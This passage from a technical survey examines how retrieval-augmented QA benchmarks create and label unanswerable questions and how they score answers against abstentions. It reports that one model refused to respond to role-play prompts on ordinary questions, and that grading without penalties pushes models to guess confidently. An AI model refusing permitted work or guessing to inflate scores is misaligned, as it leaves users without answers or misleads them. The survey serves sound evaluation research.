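| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.6% | 80.5% | 77.9% | 84.9% | 79.6% |
| Llama-2-13B | 15.9% | 55.7% | 61.1% | 60.2% | 53.1% |
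| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 8.9% | 51.3% | 53.1% | 60.2% | 61.9% |

Five of the six models did better with the phrases about Bob, while Mistral-7B answered one fewer question correctly. The attributed prompt was the weakest of the four additions for GPT-3.5, but it did slightly better than the opinion-based prompt for four of these six models. The differences between the two prompts are mostly one or two questions, so there is little reason to prefer either for models of this size.

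Zhang and colleagues give no separate figures for answerable and unanswerable items, which makes the scores hard to interpret. On this set, a program that always abstained would get 44.2%, and one that answered every answerable item correctly but never abstained would get 55.8%. Llama-2-13B's score with documents corresponds to 63 correct replies, the same as the number of answerable items. It may have answered all of those items correctly and never abstained, or missed many of them and abstained often.

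The scoring may also count a correct refusal as an error, because a reply is marked correct only if it contains the expected text. This matters on an abstention test, where declining should be correct for nearly half of the items. Llama-3.1-8B scored only 48.6% with KRE, a competing method that uses role-play prompts to change how a model handles conflicting information, and Zhang and colleagues explain that the model refused to respond. Qwen2.5-7B reached 86.7% with the same method, higher than with FaithfulRAG.

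Liu, Shang and Zhang (2025), in *TruthfulRAG*, report accuracies that are also consistent with a set of 113 questions. They describe the set as a test of outdated knowledge and don't mention that some of its questions are unanswerable. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 43.4% without documents, 67.3% with them and 85.0% with the paper's method. The method breaks the documents into individual facts, links them in a graph, and gives the model the chains of facts that most increase its uncertainty compared with answering from memory. Liu and colleagues treat a rise in uncertainty as a sign that the documents contradict what the model remembers. That makes sense when the documents contain a newer answer, but when they contain no answer, greater uncertainty could equally be a reason to abstain. A single accuracy figure combines both cases, so it cannot show which one the method handles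 better.

None of these scores matches the 94.4% overall accuracy that GPT-3.5 reached in 2023 with the combined prompt and no demonstrations. This doesn't mean that models have become worse, because the 2025 experiments mostly used much smaller models, and Zhang and colleagues checked written replies, whereas GPT-3.5 only had to give the right choice the highest probability. All of these figures are best read as historical results. A database at Stanford's AIMS lab already lists the original RealTime QA of Kasai and colleagues as saturated, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them. The database does not rate the abstention version.

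### What became of the prompts

*Know Or Not* (2025) adapts the opinion-based prompt for tests on other collections of documents. It presents the context as a numbered list of things that someone believes, and the model has to cite one of them or reply that it doesn't know what to say. Unlike the original, this version includes an explicit instruction for when no relevant opinion is available. If a model abstains more often with it, the cause could be the opinion framing or the added instruction.

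A direct instruction can work without a narrator. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a general prompt that included a request to reply "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient increased abstention without greatly reducing the number of replies to answerable questions. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* likewise asks models to use only the context and not to guess. The model first reasons about whether the context is sufficient, then writes an answer or "I don't know", and a judge labels the reply as correct, incorrect or an abstention. These labels separate wrong answers from abstentions, which a single accuracy figure would combine.

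Small models still have difficulty abstaining, according to *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026). It tests each question with four kinds of context: supportive, degraded but still answerable, missing the answer, and misleading. For the misleading contexts, the researchers replace the correct answer in a passage with a plausible false one, and only abstaining counts as correct. Strict rules on output format prevent badly formatted replies from being counted as reasoning failures.

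Zhou and colleagues altered passages in much the same way in the Bosco example, but they counted repeating the false answer as correct. A model that did perfectly on one of these tests would fail the other, because the Bosco test requires it to report what the document states, while the 2026 test requires it to notice that the document is wrong. It may be able to notice this only by comparing the passage with its own memory. The 113 news questions avoid this conflict because the documents for the unanswerable questions lack the answer rather than giving a false one.

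## How items are made and labelled unanswerable

Zhou and colleagues got their 50 unanswerable items by keeping quiz questions for which the search had failed. Other test builders create such items deliberately, for example by removing every document that contains the answer. The method affects how hard the items are and how certain anyone can be that the answer is missing. Test builders also need a rule for checking whether each context contains the answer. The easiest rule is to search the documents for the words of the answer, but it is often wrong.

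### Six ways to make an item

| Method | What the test builder does | What the items test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep real search failures | Runs a search and keeps the questions whose results lack the answer | Abstaining in ordinary use | The items reflect one search system |
| Supply only near-miss documents | Collects search results on the topic and leaves out those with the answer | Distinguishing a related text from one that answers the question | Some answers slip past the check |
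| Supply random documents | Pairs the question with text on another subject | Noticing that the text is off topic | Too easy |
| Delete the evidence | Removes the supporting passages from the collection before the search | Noticing a gap in otherwise good material | Other passages may repeat the answer |
| Edit the question | Changes a name, date or other detail so that the document no longer fits | Reading the question closely | The wording can give the item away |
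| Ask about later events | Uses a collection that ends before the event | Noticing a temporal gap | The model may guess the answer or already know it |

Real search failures are common enough to build a large test from. In *Toward Robust RALMs*, Park and Lee (2024) retrieved five Wikipedia passages for each question in four standard collections. They counted a question as unanswerable if none of its passages contained the answer string, which left 24% to 35% of questions unanswerable, depending on the collection. They instructed models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents had no answer. On the unanswerable questions from Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini gave this reply 44.08% of the time and Gemma-7B, a small open model from Google, 52.41%. However, Gemma also gave it for 28.59% of the questions whose passages did contain the answer string.

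Deleting evidence lets the test builder choose which questions become unanswerable. It works only if nothing else in the collection contains the answer, which is hard to guarantee with news because several outlets usually report the same facts. *NeoQA* avoids this problem by using invented news events.

The crowdworkers who wrote SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions often did so by editing an answerable one. With news, someone could take an article about the 2022 World Cup final and a question about who won, then change the year in the question to 2018. The article doesn't contain the answer to the new question, but many models can still answer "France" from their training data.

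Questions about events that happened after the documents were written can be labelled unanswerable fairly reliably, since a document cannot report something that has not happened yet. *DeclineCraft* (2026), for example, takes its unanswerable questions from pages of a Minecraft wiki created after its document collection ends. However, an older article may still contain the answer if it gives the date of a scheduled event or a prediction that turned out to be right.

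### RGB: the same questions with and without the answer

The Retrieval-Augmented Generation Benchmark (RGB) uses documents that are related to the question but do not contain the answer. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They built it from recent news so that models would be unlikely to know the answers already. ChatGPT read each article and wrote a description of the event, a question and an answer. The researchers then checked the answers by hand and dropped questions that were hard to answer with a search engine, which left 600 base questions, half in English and half in Chinese.

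For each question, the researchers fetched ten web pages through Google and cut the text into chunks of up to 300 tokens. A retrieval model picked the 30 chunks that best matched the question, and the researchers added the short excerpts from Google's results. They called a document positive if it contained the answer and negative if it did not. Most negative documents are closely related to the question, such as reports about the 2021 Nobel Prize in Literature for a question about the 2022 prize.

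Every prompt contains five documents. Chen and colleagues used zero to four negative documents to test whether models could still find the answer, and five to test whether they abstained. The same base questions therefore appear with and without the answer, unlike in Zhou and colleagues' set, so the question alone does not determine whether a model should abstain.

Chen and colleagues instructed the model to answer if the documents contained the answer and otherwise to write "I can not answer the question because of the insufficient information in documents." They counted abstentions by looking for this exact sentence and, separately, by having ChatGPT judge whether a reply declined in any wording. The table shows accuracy when all five documents contained the answer, followed by abstention rates when none did.

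| Model | Correct answers, English | Exact sentence, English | Judged by ChatGPT, English | Exact sentence, Chinese | Judged by ChatGPT, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 96.33% | 24.67% | 45.00% | 5.33% | 43.33% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 93.67% | 9.00% | 25.00% | 6.33% | 17.00% |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 91.33% | 10.33% | 41.33% | 6.33% | 36.33% |
| Vicuna-7B | 87.67% | 17.00% | 33.33% | 3.37% | 24.67% |
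| Qwen-7B-Chat | 94.33% | 31.00% | 35.67% | 8.67% | 25.33% |
| BELLE-7B | 83.33% | 5.67% | 32.33% | 5.33% | 13.67% |

ChatGPT answered 289 of the 300 English questions correctly when every document contained the answer. When no document contained it, ChatGPT declined to answer at most 135 of them. Near-miss documents caused fewer errors when at least one other document contained the answer. With four near-miss documents and one that contained the answer, ChatGPT still answered 76.00% of the questions correctly.

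Chen and colleagues give two examples of failures to abstain, both by ChatGLM2-6B, an open model from Tsinghua University in China. One question asked which country won the most medals at the 2022 Winter Olympics. The correct answer is Norway, but the model answered Germany, with 31 medals, which was Germany's total at the 2018 Games. Norway also won the most medals in 2018, so the answer was wrong for that year too. The model's medal counts also did not add up, since it listed 14 gold, 14 bronze and 31 silver medals but gave a total of 31.

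The other question was who would direct a film called *Irredeemable*. The model answered Adam McKay, based on a report that the studio Fox had attached the "writer-director" to the project, but the reference answer is Jeymes Samuel. Chen and colleagues count this as an error because the report did not explicitly name McKay as director. That seems a little harsh, because many readers would draw the same conclusion.

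RGB simulates search failures using documents from real searches. Chen and colleagues had already dropped the questions that search engines handled badly, so an ordinary search would usually have found the answers to the rest. The negative documents come from these successful searches and may be closer to the topic than the results of a real failed search, such as the biography in the Mo Farah example. If so, RGB is harder than everyday use in this respect.

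Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues (2026) later repeated the test with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini in *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph*. They turned the documents for each question into a network of people, things and the relations between them, and gave the model this network as its context. They tried four prompts with this method and compared the results with RGB's original setup. The best prompt told the model to rely only on the external documents and to decline if they were insufficient. With it, GPT-4o-mini declined 42.66% of the time and GPT-3.5 33%. With the default prompt of the software that builds the network, GPT-4o-mini declined only 12.66%.

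These rates look no better than ChatGPT's 45% from 2023, but the two studies probably counted abstentions differently. In the 2026 study, GPT-3.5, the model that Chen and colleagues tested as ChatGPT, declined less than 33% of the time with RGB's original setup. That fits the 24.67% for the exact sentence, but not the 45% that ChatGPT judged to be refusals. GPT-4o-mini may also have learned some of the answers in training, because it is newer than the news in RGB. Its accuracy with the original setup did not fall as the number of negative documents rose, which Amamou and colleagues attribute to its internal knowledge. Both models are old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

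### Why random documents are too easy

It would be simpler to pair each question with a random document, which almost never contains the answer. In *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering*, Abdumalikov, Minervini and Kementchedjhieva (2024) tested what a model learns from such pairs. They trained T5-XL, an older Google language model, on questions from Natural Questions. Some questions came with a passage that contained the answer, and others came with a random passage, for which the correct output was "unanswerable". On new questions with random passages, the model abstained 98.0% of the time.

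Abdumalikov and colleagues then had ChatGPT write two harder passages for each question. The first discussed the question without giving the answer, and the second mentioned the answer without discussing the question. When the question was who played King Joffrey in *Game of Thrones*, the first passage praised the actor's performance but did not name him. The second named the actor, Jack Gleeson, but described him walking through Dublin and painting in his apartment.

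The model abstained on 1.1% of the items with a passage about the question, and on 68.1% of those with a passage that merely mentioned the answer. It had apparently learned to check whether the passage was on topic, which is enough to recognize random passages but not near misses. The model would have scored almost perfectly on a test with random documents.

Adding the unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0 to the training data raised the two rates to 99.9% and 100.0%. Each of these questions comes with a paragraph on the same topic, so the model could no longer rely on the topic alone. But the test contained only unanswerable items, so it does not show whether the retrained model also declined questions it could have answered. ChatGPT's passages were only one or two sentences long, which makes them easier to check than five news articles.

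Near-miss documents can also differ in how misleading they are. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured this by giving a model one passage that did not contain the answer and telling it to write "NO-RESPONSE" in such cases. The distracting effect of passage p for question q is the probability that the model does not abstain:

DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

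A passage scores 0 if the model always abstains when given it, and 1 if the model always answers. Amiraz and colleagues use the score mainly to compare passages for the same question, because a model might also answer from memory. Most passages scored close to 0 or 1.

Among passages without the answer, those that the search system ranked higher were, on average, more distracting to the model reading them. Adding a reranker, a second model that reorders the search results, made the top ones even more distracting. Unanswerable items built with a weak search system may therefore be easier than those built with a strong one, even if every label is correct.

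If a search returns no good near misses, a language model can write some. Amiraz and colleagues used four types: a passage on a related topic, one about a hypothetical or different situation, one that denies a wrong answer, and one that presents a wrong answer as uncertain. For example, if the question is when Abraham Lincoln was born, the passage on a related topic gives his son Robert's birth date.

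News naturally contains wrong answers that are stated tentatively, because journalists speculate before an announcement. One RGB question asked for the name of Apple's headset, which is Vision Pro. ChatGLM2-6B answered "Apple Reality Pro", a name from earlier predictions, although another document in the prompt contained the correct name.

### When a context is sufficient

Labelling an item requires a definition of when documents answer a question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes one that needs no answer key. The context is sufficient if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in the context. Otherwise it is insufficient, for instance because the information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. A plausible answer must be of the right type, so a question about someone's birthplace needs a location.

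A context is sufficient if the reader can answer the question by combining facts in it, without assuming a missing one. A context stating only that Bob's mother was born in New York is insufficient to answer where Bob was born. It becomes sufficient if it also states that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

Ambiguous contexts are harder to label. Suppose the question is which country Ali lives in, and the context states only that Ali lives in Paris. Joren and colleagues label this context insufficient, because Ali might live in Paris, France, or Paris, Texas. If the context adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient, since no train runs from Texas to France.

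Most people would probably answer "France" without hearing about the train, and that answer is plausible. The example therefore adds to the basic definition a requirement that the context settle which answer is right when several are plausible. How strictly to apply this is a matter of judgment. Doubting that "Paris" means the French capital seems pedantic, but a report of protests in "Georgia" could easily be about either the country or the US state.

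Joren and colleagues also do not require the plausible answer to be true, because a system in use has no answer key and the answer keys of existing tests contain errors. Some items labelled unanswerable in RGB may therefore have sufficient context by this definition. For example, the report about Adam McKay arguably makes him a plausible answer to the question about *Irredeemable*, even though someone else got the job.

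This is a particular problem for news, where an old article can give a definite answer that is now outdated. Joren and colleagues' instructions for automatic labelling therefore include the date of the question. This can help only if the documents are dated too, as the articles about Andrew Cuomo were.

### Labelling contexts automatically

People can apply the definition by hand, but that is slow for thousands of items. The automatic rule that takes the least work is string matching, which labels a context as answerable if it contains the text of the reference answer. RGB uses this rule, as do Park and Lee.

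String matching can mislabel both unanswerable and answerable items. Suppose the question is when an airport will reopen and the reference answer is "July 14". An article about a parade in the same city on July 14 contains this text, so the rule labels the item answerable and penalizes a model that correctly abstains. An article that says "Flights will resume on 14 July" does not contain the exact text, so the rule labels the item unanswerable and penalizes a model that gives the right date.

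The second mistake occurred in RGB. In *Some issues trying Rejection Rate*, GitHub user alvelvis (2024) found that a model correctly answered some questions labelled unanswerable. One was how much Elon Musk had paid for Twitter. The reference answer was "44 billion", but two of the negative documents contained "$44bn". A reply on behalf of the dataset confirmed that the matching rule had caused the mistake. Another user reported a very large number of similar cases. In that user's example, a Chinese article about a deadly crush at a temple gave the death toll in Chinese characters, while the user gave the answer as "12".

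In March 2024, the researchers released a refined version of RGB. According to a copy of its description on Ecosyste.ms, the changes included removing incorrect positive and negative documents. The 2023 results come from the original data, so some replies counted as failures to abstain may have been correct answers. This would make the published abstention rates too low by an unknown amount.

Park and Lee used string matching both to label items and to check the models' answers, so their results could have the same problem at both steps. If a document and a reply both contain "$44bn" but the answer key has "44 billion", the item counts as unanswerable and the correct reply counts as a hallucination.

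An entailment model, which judges whether one text implies another, can avoid some of these mistakes. If the context implies that the reference answer is the answer to the question, the context counts as sufficient. But a context can be sufficient without implying the reference answer. In one of Park and Lee's examples, the question is how many countries belong to OPEC, the organization of oil exporters, and the reference answer is 14. One retrieved passage gives 15 members as of June 2018. That is a definite answer, but string matching and entailment would both label the passage insufficient on its own because it doesn't match the reference answer.

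Joren and colleagues also had a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, apply their definition directly. They instructed it to list the questions someone would have to settle to reach a label, answer them step by step, and then decide whether the context was sufficient. They gave it one worked example but no reference answer.

The methods were compared on 115 questions with hand-labelled contexts. The set is deliberately difficult, with many contexts that mention the right people or things but do not answer the question. The published precision and recall imply 62 sufficient and 53 insufficient contexts, and the last two columns of the table give the resulting error counts.

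| Method | Needs a reference answer | Accuracy | Insufficient contexts labelled sufficient | Sufficient contexts labelled insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with one example | No | 93.0% | 4 | 4 |
| FLAMe, a smaller Google model for grading | No | 87.8% | 10 | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro without an example | No | 87.0% | 7 | 8 |
| TRUE-NLI, an entailment model | Yes | 82.6% | 3 | 17 |
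| Search for the answer string | Yes | 80.9% | 7 | 15 |

String matching was 80.9% accurate, but most of its errors were sufficient contexts labelled insufficient, which affect the items an abstention test depends on. It labelled 61 contexts insufficient, and 15 of these, about a quarter, were sufficient. A model that always responded correctly would therefore get only about 75% for unanswerable accuracy on items labelled this way. The entailment model made the same mistake on 17 of the 67 contexts it labelled insufficient, even though Joren and colleagues had tuned its threshold on the same set. Gemini, given one example, made it on 4 of 53.

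String matching would probably do better on easier items. The set is also small, so the gap between string matching and the entailment model is only two items, but Gemini, when given an example, made less than half as many errors as either method.

### When better search makes the labels worse

In some datasets, people or a program have marked the documents relevant to each question, known as gold documents. A test builder can label a context unanswerable if it includes none of them. The label is wrong when an unmarked document in the context contains the answer. Kochergin and Konovalov (2026) found in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* that this happens more often as search improves.

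They ran four search methods on 858 questions from conversations about subjects such as medicine, law and biology. One question was why glucose meters detect glucose but not other sugars. The search returned a document with the answer, which is that the meter uses an enzyme specific to glucose. The gold document contained the same passage word for word, but the search had not returned it. The rule therefore labelled the context insufficient, so a model would have received credit for abstaining and none for answering correctly.

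Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft, judged whether each context supported the reference answer. Among contexts without a gold document, 28% contained the answer with the weakest search method and 72% with the strongest. The rule labels contexts without a gold document insufficient. Excluding contexts with a partial answer, this label was correct about 68% of the time with the weakest method but only 10% with the strongest. When Claude Opus 5.5 checked a sample without seeing the labels, the corresponding figures were 70% and 21%.

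Part of the decline occurs because strong search leaves few contexts that really lack the answer, so mistaken labels make up a larger share of the "insufficient" labels. But a further test with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, confirms that the mistakes are real. For three of the search methods, the model correctly answered 62% to 67% of the questions whose contexts the rule had wrongly labelled insufficient. Without documents, it mostly abstained, as instructed, and answered only 1% of the same questions correctly, so its correct answers came from the documents.

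When a news test creates unanswerable items by deleting an article, a system that searches more thoroughly is more likely to find another report of the same event and be penalized for answering. Kochergin and Konovalov recommend checking what each retrieved context contains, which avoids this problem.

The accuracy of such checks depends on the model that does them. Kochergin and Konovalov gave their raters contexts from unrelated conversations, which should hardly ever contain the answer. Qwen3-14B labelled none of the 858 sufficient and phi-4 labelled 4.1% sufficient, but SmolLM3-3B, a much smaller model, labelled 30.7% sufficient. Phi-4 also made the opposite mistake and rejected 59 of the 858 contexts made up of gold documents. All the raters found the same decline with better search, but its size varied between them, so a test builder should check a sample by hand before trusting an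 automatic rater.

### Questions that resist shortcuts

A model can also do well on correctly labelled items for the wrong reasons. Kochergin and Konovalov cite a competition whose answer-writing part gave empty reference passages with every unanswerable item. A model could get these items right by abstaining whenever the passages were empty.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries*, developed a method for making harder items, called CRUMQs. A multi-hop question, such as "Where was the winner of last week's election born?", requires several facts. A model can sometimes skip a step. If the documents mention only one birthplace, it can give that place without working out who won.

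Their method starts from an existing document collection and has five steps:

1. A language model extracts topics from the collection.
2. A program gathers recent articles on each topic from Google News and from scientific sources such as PubMed.
3. A language model writes questions that require combining two to six chunks of text, at least one of them from the new articles.
4. A search looks for each question in the original collection, and a language model checks that the ten best results do not answer it.
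5. Further checks remove questions that need fewer steps than intended, have more than one correct answer or fail other quality criteria.

If all the chunks come from new articles, the original collection should contain none of the needed facts. If some come from the original collection, a system will find only part of the answer. These partly answerable questions resemble near misses because the retrieved documents are relevant and even useful but lack an essential fact.

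Liu and colleagues made 3,048 such questions from two document collections. Systems using GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave acceptable responses to these questions less often than to those from UAEval4RAG, an earlier set of unanswerable questions. The systems did worse as the number of steps increased. They answered some of the questions correctly, which suggests that they could answer a few from memory.

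To measure shortcuts, Liu and colleagues gave models the source passages and compared the models' normal scores with their scores on a probe that can be solved without connecting the passages. On the probe, models kept up to 96.7% of their normal score for MultiHop-RAG, an earlier set of news questions, but at most 23.6% for CRUMQs.

This is good evidence that models cannot easily skip steps when they answer these questions. It is weaker evidence about abstention, because a model could still recognize the unanswerable questions by their style. A language model wrote all of them, and many combine facts in ways that ordinary users rarely ask about. If a test mixed them with simpler answerable questions, a model could do well by declining anything complicated. A classifier that sees only the questions, like the one Asai and Choi used on Natural Questions, would show how much these cues help.

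The fourth step also has a weakness because it checks only ten results from one search. If the answer is elsewhere in the collection, a system with better search could find it and lose credit for a correct answer, as in the glucose example. The risk is smaller for recent news because a collection made before an event is unlikely to contain facts about it.

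## Scoring answers and abstentions together

Once every item has a label, the test's score has to reflect both answering when the documents contain the answer and abstaining when they don't. The choice of formula matters because two reasonable formulas can rank two prompts in opposite orders.

### What a balanced set secures

The simplest score is overall accuracy, the share of all items with the right response:

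overall accuracy = π · A + (1 − π) · U

Here A is answerable accuracy, U is unanswerable accuracy, and π is the share of answerable items. A score is hard to interpret without knowing what a program could get if it never judged whether the documents contain the answer. The table gives the scores of two such programs on the set that Zhou and colleagues built from RealTime QA and on NeoQA, a test with invented news.

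| Strategy | Zhou and colleagues (63 answerable, 50 unanswerable) | NeoQA (1,157 answerable, 4,802 unanswerable) |
|---|---|---|
| Always abstain | 44% | 81% |
| Read perfectly but never abstain | 56% | 19% |

On NeoQA, a model that always abstained would score far higher than any model in the main experiment. The best of those models got about 48% of the items right, judging by its published scores on each type of question.

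Balance keeps both strategies near 50%, so a model that scores 90% on a balanced set must be distinguishing answerable from unanswerable questions, though a score of 60% does not establish this. The test builder also chooses π. In Park and Lee's searches, only about a quarter to a third of questions counted as unanswerable, so a balanced test has a larger share of unanswerable questions than those searches produced. If a test reports A and U separately, readers can use the value of π that fits their own system.

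### One result, two rankings

*NeoQA* combines the two accuracies with their harmonic mean, which it calls the ADTScore (Answer Deflection Tradeoff Score):

ADTScore = 2 · A · U / (A + U)

This score does not depend on how many items of each kind there are, and it drops sharply if either accuracy is low. A model with accuracies of 90% and 10% scores 18%, although the plain average is 50%. Both strategies in the table above score zero.

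The scoring formula matters a lot when comparing prompts for Llama-2-7B with demonstrations on the RealTime QA set. The model abstained correctly 11 more times with the combined prompt than with the base prompt, but gave 8 fewer correct answers.

| Measure | Base prompt | Combined prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable accuracy | 56.5% | 43.5% |
| Unanswerable accuracy | 69.4% | 91.8% |
| Overall accuracy | 62.2% | 64.9% |
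| Plain average of the two accuracies | 62.9% | 67.7% |
| Harmonic mean | 62.3% | 59.0% |

Overall accuracy is higher with the combined prompt, because 11 is more than 8. The plain average of the two accuracies is also higher with the combined prompt, but their harmonic mean is higher with the base prompt. Both averages give the two halves equal weight, but the harmonic mean also penalizes the gap between the two accuracies, which grew from 13 points with the base prompt to 48 with the combined prompt.

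Neither ranking is correct for every use. Overall accuracy would favor the base prompt if more than about 63.5% of the questions were answerable, as they were in Park and Lee's searches. The harmonic mean does not depend on the share of answerable questions, but its particular trade-off between answering and abstaining does not follow from users' needs. A newspaper archive that must never invent a fact might accept losing some answers by using the combined prompt.

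### What 49 questions can establish

Small samples add another uncertainty. GPT-3.5 without demonstrations correctly abstained on 15 of 49 unanswerable items with the base prompt and 43 of 49 with the combined one. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate which true rates are compatible with such a count, and it works better than the simplest formula when samples are small or rates are near 0% or 100%. For an observed rate p on n items, its limits are

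(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. This gives 19.5% to 44.5% for the base prompt and 75.8% to 94.3% for the combined prompt. The intervals are far apart, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

GPT-3.5 answered all the answerable items correctly, but the overall accuracies imply that there were about 59 that counted. By the same formula, a score of 59 out of 59 is compatible with a true rate as low as 94%. The combined prompt could therefore reduce correct answers by a few per hundred without the loss showing up in this test.

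When two prompts are tested on the same questions, a sign test compares them better than separate intervals do. It uses only the questions on which one prompt succeeded and the other failed. If the prompts are equally good, each of these questions is as likely to favor one as the other. With five such questions, all five would favor the same prompt by chance 6.25% of the time (2 × ½⁵). With six, this would happen 3.1% of the time. A difference of fewer than six questions therefore cannot be significant at the usual 5% threshold.

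GPT-3.5's scores with the instructed, opinion-based and combined prompts differ by at most three questions, too few to rank them. Zhou and colleagues don't publish results for individual questions, but the totals limit how many questions could have favored the lower-scoring prompt in each comparison. Even in the worst case, the base prompt is significantly worse than each of the other four, and the attributed prompt is significantly worse than the combined one. With demonstrations, the combined prompt's eight-question lead over the base prompt is statistically significant only if no more than two questions favored the base prompt.

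For Llama-2, the 11 extra abstentions pass the test in every case, but the 8 lost answers pass only under the same condition. The benefit of the combined prompt is therefore better established than its drawback.

This covers only chance variation among similar questions, not wrong labels or the possibility that news from another summer would be harder. To estimate a rate near 50% to within five percentage points, a test needs about 380 questions of the kind being measured. A large set with unequal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions can therefore be more informative than a small balanced one, provided the results for each kind are reported separately.

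### Scoring the model's confidence

The scores so far use only the model's final choice. The Brier score, which Zhou and colleagues also report, uses the probability behind it:

Brier score = (1/N) · Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability of "I don't know" on item i of N, and yᵢ is 1 if that item is unanswerable and 0 otherwise. Suppose the true chance that a certain kind of item is unanswerable is q. A model that always states p for such items can expect a score of

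q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

which is lowest when p = q. Exaggerating or understating its confidence can only hurt the model. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use this property in training. Their models write an answer and a numerical confidence, and the reward combines a point for a correct answer with a Brier score for the confidence.

In Zhou and colleagues' test, Llama-2's Brier scores ranged from 26.0 to 30.0 across all five prompts, with and without demonstrations, all worse than the 25 that a constant estimate of 50% would score. This was true even when Llama-2 correctly abstained on 91.8% of the unanswerable items, so its high abstention rate hid how poor its probability estimates were.

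The Brier score is also limited, because it measures only how well a model recognizes whether the documents contain an answer, not whether the model's answer is right. If a model gives 10% to "I don't know" and 90% to the wrong country on an answerable item, its penalty is only 0.01.

Two other measures describe what a user actually receives:

coverage = questions answered / all questions

selective accuracy = questions answered correctly / questions answered

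GPT-3.5 got every answerable item right without demonstrations, so those results can be converted to coverage and selective accuracy. With the base prompt, it answered all 59 answerable items and 34 of the 49 unanswerable ones, which gives 86% coverage and 63% selective accuracy (the share of its answers that were correct). With the combined prompt, coverage fell to 60% and selective accuracy rose to 91%. A perfect system would have 55% coverage, the share of items with an answer in the documents.

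A system can inflate its selective accuracy by answering only the easiest questions, so reports should give coverage alongside it. If the system has a confidence score for each answer, its builders can choose any coverage by moving the threshold below which it abstains. Joren and colleagues plot selective accuracy against coverage for this reason. Readers can then compare two methods at the same coverage, so that neither gains by answering fewer questions.

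The same conversion is impossible for Llama-2 because Zhou and colleagues report that it missed 27 answerable items with the base prompt and 35 with the combined one, but not how many of these misses were abstentions rather than wrong answers. These failures are very different for a user, so a test should split answerable items into correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

### Charging for wrong answers

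Penalty scoring makes the cost of a wrong answer explicit. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold that the test builder chooses. If the model's chance of being right is p, it can expect

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.5 a wrong answer costs 1 point, with t = 0.75 it costs 3, and with t = 0.9 it costs 9. The average score can also be written as

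coverage · (selective accuracy − t) / (1 − t)

so answering more questions helps only as long as selective accuracy stays above t.

For Llama-2, which prompt scores higher depends on how its misses on answerable items divide into abstentions and wrong answers, and that split is missing. If all the misses were abstentions, a penalty of 1 gives the base prompt 35 − 15 = 20 points and the combined prompt 27 − 4 = 23. With a penalty of 3, the scores are −10 and 15. If all the misses were wrong answers, a penalty of 1 gives −7 for the base prompt and −12 for the combined one, so the base prompt scores higher, but both score below the 0 points for always abstaining.

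Some exams for people have long penalized wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech (2025) argue that models make things up partly because most AI tests lack such penalties. If a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a guess might earn a point and abstaining can't, so guessing is always the better strategy, however unsure the model is. Developers choose and tune models by their scores on such tests, so they end up favoring models that guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

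They add that search does not remove the problem, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search fails.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Two small OpenAI models answered the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA without being told how the test scores errors.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Score with a penalty of 1 |
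|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

Accuracy ranks o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, although more than three quarters of o4-mini's replies were wrong. GPT-5-mini scored lower because it abstained more often, not because it could answer fewer questions correctly. When it was told to always make its best guess, it got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

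The argument depends on abstaining never earning a point, so it applies only partly to the news test. In the RealTime QA set, "I don't know" is the correct choice for nearly half of the items. A model maximizes its expected score there by abstaining whenever it assigns a higher probability to the answer being missing than to its best candidate being right. The labelled unanswerable items therefore remove the incentive to guess every time, but a wrong answer still scores the same as an unnecessary abstention. A penalty for wrong answers would make them score lower.

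### Does stating the penalty change what models do?

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt, including the penalty for a wrong answer. They tried this in early 2026 with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, each model scored below zero, so always abstaining would have done better.

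Another test used a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers are inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, which would discourage a developer from using it. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised the average score from 0.18 to 0.30.

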